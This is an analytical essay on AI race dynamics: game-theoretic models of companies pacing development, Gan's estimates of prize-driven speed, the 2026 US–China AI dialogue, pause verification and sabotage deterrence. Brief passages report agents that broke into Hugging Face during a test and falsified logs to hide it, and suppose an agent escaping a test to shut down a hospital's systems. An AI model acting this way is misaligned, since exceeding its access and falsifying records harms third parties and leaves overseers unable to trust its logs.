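The right-hand side is the profit growth that the companies give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.5, *α* − *β* is 0.1 and time runs in years, profits grow by 10 percent a year under racing and 5 percent under pacing. The companies therefore prefer joint pacing if the hazard is at least 5 percent a year. That threshold is high from the public's point of view, because a hazard of 5 percent a year means a 39 percent chance of disaster within a decade. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

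### Preferring to pace and actually pacing

That condition compares two outcomes for both companies together, but each would decide whether to slow down based on what it expects its rival to do.

Suppose *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more than 5 percent of growth a year. Its own capability grows half as fast, which costs (1 − *g*)*α*, or 15 percent, and its rival gives up nothing in return. Against a rival that always races, slowing down therefore makes sense only if the hazard exceeds 15 percent. This gives three ranges:

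| Hazard per year in the example | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 5–15% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both |

The lower limit has the same formula as the payoff condition because a company can always, by racing, guarantee itself at least what joint racing would give it. The upper limit is separate from that condition. If *α* were 0.5 and *β* 0.4, the companies would still prefer joint pacing above 5 percent, but racing would remain stable up to 25 percent.

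The middle range resembles a stag hunt, and we can use an example from the paper to calculate how much trust slowing down requires. One company is slightly ahead and exactly on the safety threshold. If it slows down and its rival races on after catching up, the company loses about 1.5 percent of the value it would have had from racing. If the rival slows down too, the company gains about 7 percent. On these figures, it should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17 percent chance that the rival will do the same.

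Even when the hazard is high, a leader already far above the threshold may keep racing, because its existing system would remain dangerous throughout the long wait for safety to catch up. In this model, companies that intend to pace need to start early.

### Faster safety progress and hidden models

Both limits fall as safety progress gets faster. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the first limit drops from 5 to 1 percent and the second from 15 to 3 percent. The companies can then pace without giving up much growth.

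However, faster safety progress does not always rule out racing. Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to the leader's distance above the threshold, rather than staying constant. When safety advances almost as fast as the companies can, racing gains them very little, but it also takes them above the threshold very slowly, so the danger shrinks along with the temptation to race.

We can illustrate this by setting the example's discount rate at 15 percent and measuring distance in years of full-speed development. At *g* = 0.5, racing is stable if each year of distance adds less than about 9 percentage points to the annual hazard. As *g* approaches 1, that limit falls to 1.5 points. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the limit stays positive for this kind of hazard, not for every kind.

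Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, each company sees its rival's new AI systems only when the rival releases them, after a fixed delay. A company that breaks an agreement can build up a lead during the delay and keep it even if its rival then starts racing. With the original constant hazard at 6 percent a year, pacing holds in the example only if the delay is at most about one year. At 5.5 percent, the delay can be at most six months.

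Amodei's first step could therefore help with his second. Evaluators who saw unreleased AI systems could warn rivals long before release, but only if companies let them share what they found. The theoretical model may still understate the danger of secrecy because it leaves out risks from AI systems before their release. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The model also leaves out free riding. It assumes the safety threshold rises at the same speed no matter how little the companies spend on safety, so neither can rely on the other to pay for it. If the companies had to fund safety research themselves, a slowdown might give them time to do it but not a reason to pay for it.

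### How much of the speed comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. It models three companies as they progress from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a company that moves more slowly reaches each level of capability with better safeguards. A catastrophe caused by any one company ruins all three.

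Gan asks how much safety a month of delay must buy before a company accepts it. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept another month as long as it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A company deciding for itself demands a reduction of about 8.3 points, made up of three parts:

- 0.25 points for discounting, because profits that come later are worth less
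- 0.5 points because the company counts only a third of the hazard it creates
- 7.5 points for the contest, because delay lowers its chance of winning a large commercial prize

In general, with *N* companies and a monthly discount rate of *r*, the required reduction is

*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *π* (pi) is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and *κ* (kappa) measures how much arriving early improves a company's chance of winning. Gan sets *π* at 0.5 and *κ* at 0.075. At that value of *κ*, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

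The table shows the results. The length of the period in the third row comes from applying Gan's formula.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Race in which each company counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
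| Race with no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule in the last row, a company with 100,000 chips would use 60 of them for capability research instead of 50,000, which is close to a complete stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes something much milder. It calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and instead asks for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own development. The rule with a 12-month limit is closer to the extra year or two Amodei wants, but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

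The share of the danger that comes from the race depends on what we remove first. Taking away the prize for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each company already counted all the danger it created, taking away the prize would close only a further 39 percent of the gap. The prize and the uncounted danger amplify each other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger is also more willing to take risks for the prize. Making companies liable for all the danger they create would therefore help a great deal even if the prize remained.

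### What the model assumes

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model. Gan takes both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, along with the project's judgment that requiring companies to prove their safety to outside assessors would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan's other assumptions include a doubling of computing power every six months and a prize worth half the industry's final value.

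Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chooses the value of *κ* that makes them do so. The model therefore shows how strongly companies would have to want the prize if discounting and ignored hazard were their only other reasons for going so fast. It can't show that the prize causes them to race. Overconfidence, or a belief that a rival would be more dangerous, could explain some of this behaviour.

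The results also depend on how dangerous racing is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. In that case, the contest explains less of the gap than the ignored hazard does, averaged over both orders of removal. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* produces the assumed race. The survey medians that Jones cites are below that level, although they are not conditional on a race at full speed.

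Delay helps only if researchers learn more about safety in the meantime. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. Without any such learning, delay would only lengthen the companies' exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

### Pledges, audits and open research

One company slowing down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful that rivals would follow a company that slowed down. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller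 prize they may speed up.

Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, since every company still gains as much from speed as before. The accord's audits could lead companies to spend more on safety, but the companies might offset part of the benefit by going faster. If every company spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the racing companies would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending.

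The accord could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce, because an auditor already inside a company could check its speed as well as its safeguards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, what companies learn about each other helps to sustain pacing, whereas in Gan's model they choose their speed once and never respond to such information. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

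Gan's most surprising result is that all three companies would slow to the pace of the common rule, without any agreement, if each published its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each company's research would also advance all three, so each would weigh the full danger of going faster against the benefit to itself.

This is the opposite of the usual concern that open research speeds up a race, but it holds only if companies publish everything immediately. A company that published after six months would have a six-month head start, and one that kept its best findings private would still have a reason to race. Publication would also give the findings to foreign companies and to people who might misuse them, and the model does not account for this.

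### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

Critics point out that the companies asking for a slowdown would profit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could preserve its lead, and companies could use meetings about the pace of development to limit competition.

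Amodei has partly answered this by asking governments to require outside evaluators at every leading company, and he proposes legislation in his November essay. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but concedes that the model doesn't prove an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

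The two models don't show whether such an agreement would be good for the public, because both measure the benefits of pacing by the companies' own profits. They do suggest that the agreement's design matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement, the leader waits while the follower catches up, which reduces the leader's advantage instead of protecting it. Under Gan's common rule, every company slows by the same amount, so the leader stays ahead. A limit that applied only to the most capable AI models would therefore be less open to Karpf's objection than an equal slowdown for everyone.

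### Would pacing give up the lead over China?

The same difference in design creates a problem abroad, because an arrangement that lets followers catch up could let Chinese companies do so too. Amodei would prevent this with the measures in Anthropic's essay on 2028, mainly tighter export controls and an end to distillation. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance.

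Supporters of pacing can reply that the American lead leaves some room to slow down, but that room is small. The United States leads by perhaps six to nine months, while even Gan's milder rule delays the most advanced AI by 12 months. Gan's full common rule adds 51 months. The United States could lose its whole lead before the milder delay ended, unless Chinese developers also slowed down, either by agreement or because they had less American work to follow.

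## The US–China dialogue of 2026 and what a pause agreement would need

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments opened an official dialogue on AI, but nothing they have agreed to so far limits how fast either side develops it.

### What the two governments agreed

Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it would hold formal talks with Washington on governing AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) notes that both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. The first round took place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

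Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the visit resulted in a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. American officials call the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues consider sharing test methods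 riskier for rivals than agreeing on a common form for reporting incidents.

The September terms set no limit on computing power or capabilities and provide for no inspections. Even the incident channel is only an outline. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). By mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

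### What November added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent described a more specific understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new understanding appears in no written statement from the meeting. Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says only that the two countries should prevent security risks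 and ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance.

The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the meeting took place that day or what it produced.

Experts had not expected much from the dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

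### Why each side distrusts the other

McGuire's explanation is that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American accusations about distillation also make it harder to argue that China would keep a promise nobody could check.

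Many Chinese commentators suspect that the United States wants safety talks to protect its lead. Before the September summit, state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected more American restrictions whatever the talks produced. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

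American policy gives this suspicion some support. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China threatened countermeasures. The trade scholar Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), concluded that the United States wants both countries to manage the risks while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent has publicly argued for both goals.

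The governments also disagree about who should write the rules. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, while Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A bilateral channel avoids that dispute because it involves only the two governments.

### Why an incident channel is easier than a pause

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked them. A quick US warning would help China limit the damage and make retaliation less likely. Both countries would benefit immediately, without having to delay a model or give up computing power. The United States would have reason to send the warning even if it doubted that China would do the same after an accident of its own.

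In a pause, each country gives up progress immediately, but much of the benefit depends on whether the other keeps its word. A country that pauses while its rival secretly continues may lose its lead.

An incident channel still requires some trust. A warning could reveal an unreleased model's abilities or a weakness in a company's security, so a government may stay silent if it thinks nobody will trace the accident. A government that launched a deliberate attack could also call it an accident. The other side would want evidence, but logs may be unreliable, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

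Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree when to alert each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

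Governments can settle these details without knowing which country is ahead, but negotiators planning a pause would need to know how quickly the country behind could catch up.

### How a follower catches up with a leader that stops

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the earlier model of competing companies to two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up knowledge from the leader through diffusion, at a rate that depends on how far behind it is:

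follower's speed = own research + *δ* × gap

Here *δ* (delta) is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower far behind the leader has plenty to learn from it, but less as it gets closer.

For example, suppose both countries advance by 1 point a month and the follower is 6 points behind, a six-month lag. The follower's own research provides 0.2 points a month and diffusion the other 0.8. If the leader stops, the follower closes about 4.1 points in the first six months. By then diffusion has slowed so much that the remaining 1.9 points take another six months, so closing the six-month lag takes 12 months.

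In general, if the follower's own research speed stays constant at *a* and the initial gap is *G*, a halted leader stays ahead for

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months

Gan took the 12-month figure, along with the six-month lag, from the AI Futures Project's scenario rather than from data, and chose the strength of diffusion to match both. In the fitted model, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion. If China's own research contributes more than the remaining 19 percent, China would catch up sooner. With no diffusion, a follower that had kept pace six months behind would catch up in six months.

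### When slowing down at home makes the world less safe

A leader that slows down alone can reduce the danger from its own AI but increase the total danger. Gan keeps the earlier model's scenario, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is 80 percent if a foreign follower is racing too.

Gan compares several ways for the leader to slow down while the follower keeps racing. A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly danger below a limit. A model lag requires researchers to use older AI systems. The table's middle column covers the case where the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening against it, and the last column covers the case where it cannot.

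| Leader's choice | Chance of catastrophe if the first finisher ends the danger | If both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month halt, with more safety research | 29% | 94% |

Without a foreign rival, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the model lag would lower it to 68 percent. Both fail against a racing follower because they delay the leader mostly late in the period, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up at a high level of capability. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Under the risk ceiling, the chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13 to 47 percent.

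An early halt works much better because the leader does safety research before it builds the most dangerous systems. But it can last only 12 months before the follower overtakes the leader. The domestic rule that cut companies' capability research to 0.06 percent of their computing power would fail before it finished, because the follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months.

A 12-month pause by both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent if only the leader halts. An agreement helps because it can last longer. A 24-month pause by both countries reduces the chance to 7 percent, and a 36-month pause reduces it to 2.3 percent. However, if the first country to finish cannot end the danger from the other country's AI, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

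### Why time works against an agreement

Both countries may want a joint pause and still be tempted to cheat. The next table gives one country's payoffs in Gan's example, based on the value of surviving, the value of controlling advanced AI, and the cost of developing it.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A pause agreement is a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries pause, each gets a payoff of 2.5. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival keeps pausing, but both get 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme. Cheating is therefore worse than pausing when the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is just under 2.5.

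Inspectors need to discover a secret programme before the follower catches up. If the programme starts when the pause does, they have 12 months. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research capacity doubles only once a year, because each extra chip contributes less. Even so, a secret programme that starts two years into the pause has four times the research capacity of one that starts at the beginning. The visible gap in capability has not changed, but the follower can close it in less than half the time.

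Inspectors must then achieve the same 32 percent chance of discovery in fewer months, which costs more.

| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The payoff in the last column falls below 1.0 at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. From then on, each country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Gan describes such agreements as having a "clock".

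Even before that date, the result means only that cooperation can last. If each country expects the other to cheat, both still race.

### What would make a pause last longer

The results below change one feature of the example at a time. The planned pause is 36 months.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, with inspections | 25.5 |
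| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts for almost the whole pause. A follower that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

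Equal safety research makes a joint pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. Gan calculates that the follower's extra research would cut the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third. This raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, which reduces the temptation to cheat and lets each country spend more on monitoring. A great power therefore has a reason to share safety knowledge with its rival, because doing so also makes the rival more likely to keep the agreement.

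Countries could also agree not to add computing power during the pause. In the model, catch-up time falls only because research capacity grows, so a verified freeze on chips would hold it at 12 months. But companies would have to stop both building data centres and training new models.

American export controls could give inspectors more time but make China less willing to admit them. Slowing the follower's own research by 25 percent lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. But if restrictions also lead both countries to expect the leader to win more in an open race, the follower has less to gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, raising the leader's expected share of control from 50 to 55 percent brings the last month forward from 18.9 to 10.8.

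### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

The dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose, without evidence, the values that countries place on survival and control, and also invented the cost of monitoring. If accumulating chips let the follower catch up faster, they would also speed up a secret programme by the leader, but the main example holds the leader's inspection window at 12 months. If a breakout equal to the first year of full-speed progress would be decisive, letting that window shrink moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

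The game also uses lower risks than the scenario that determines catch-up times. With the scenario's risks, racing is so dangerous early on that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the other side cheating, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only after six months of safety research and ends after about ten months.

Another assumption is that the follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the frozen leader, even briefly. In the main scenario, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart in month 36 and still reach the final level first. If only the final level matters, that follower has much less reason to cheat.

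Finally, a deterrent that works on average is weak protection. At a 32 percent chance of discovery, more than two thirds of attempted breakouts would succeed. A government that wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a cheat would need about six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what either country in the example would pay for. If chips accumulate and everything else stays the same, a pause becomes harder to police, though the timing of this result is less reliable than its direction.

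### What inspectors could do now

A government could hide either a large training run or a small research project, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains why small projects are harder to detect. Developers found about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a country trying to advance the frontier would eventually need a larger, more visible test.

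Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 measures that could help to verify limits on research. Many have been in use for other purposes for decades:

- **Whistleblower rewards.** The American financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families.
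- **Resident inspectors.** The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and inspectors could work inside AI companies in the same way.
- **Surprise inspections.** The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has ever used this right.
- **Intelligence gathering.** Arms control treaties have forbidden countries from interfering with each other's agreed means of surveillance.

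Other measures need more development. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the AI system. Lie detectors are available but unreliable.

The number of people to watch is manageable for now. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI, and guesses that making the work illegal would reduce total effort to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level. But AI systems are taking over more of this research, and a government can copy them and can hide them more easily than it can hide people.

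Nobody has measured how often any combination of these tools would expose a secret AI project, so it is unknown whether existing methods meet Gan's seemingly modest requirement of one discovery every 31 months on average at the start of the pause. The secret project may also be small. In Gan's example, the follower's own research is only as productive as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would be. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not what a country loses when foreign inspectors learn how its data centres and security work. That loss could be a larger obstacle than the money for two governments that cannot yet say who will answer an incident alert.

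### Plan A, a five-year test

Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, shows how demanding a full agreement would be. In the proposal, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Gan, each country would declare its computing power and make its research transparent. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only at audited sites.

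The six years between agreement and pause are a strength of the plan, because inspectors could learn their work while mistakes were less dangerous. The pause itself is much longer than Gan's example can support. If we extend the formulas to five years and keep the other assumptions, monitoring at half the baseline cost would sustain cooperation for only a little over three years. Equal safety research would add about five months. For cooperation to last the full five years without such research, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the baseline.

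Gan's example freezes AI at an earlier stage than Plan A does, so these dates do not apply exactly to Plan A. They still show why the plan needs more than good inspections at the start. Plan A's chip counts would matter most if they led to a limit on chips. Its open research would make secret work easier to notice, but might also increase diffusion and help a cheating follower catch up sooner.

### Deterrence by sabotage

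Two rivals might restrain each other without a treaty by threatening to disable any project that came too close to dominance. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw its rival making a bid for superintelligence could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs. If those failed, it could attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected its rival to wreck the project before the project succeeded.

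This idea is appealing because neither state has to trust the other or let inspectors in. Sabotage could also be a stronger punishment than restarting a race. If it reduced a cheat's payoff in Gan's example from 1.0 to zero, a 22 percent chance of timely discovery would deter cheating, down from 32 percent.

The main objection is that neither side can tell when the other has gone too far. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, but a state trying to stop a rival's AI research would have to strike first, based on uncertain intelligence. If it waited too long, the rival might already have copied the model to other sites or become strong enough to resist. Striking too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial system, and the rival might see even a limited cyberattack as the start of a larger attack.

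Sabotage therefore requires much of the same information as a treaty, and states that fear it have a reason to hide or bury the data centres that inspectors would want to count. An agreement could at least make it clearer what counts as a violation. If both countries had declared their sites, training a large model anywhere else would break the agreement, and nobody would have to judge how close that model was to superintelligence.
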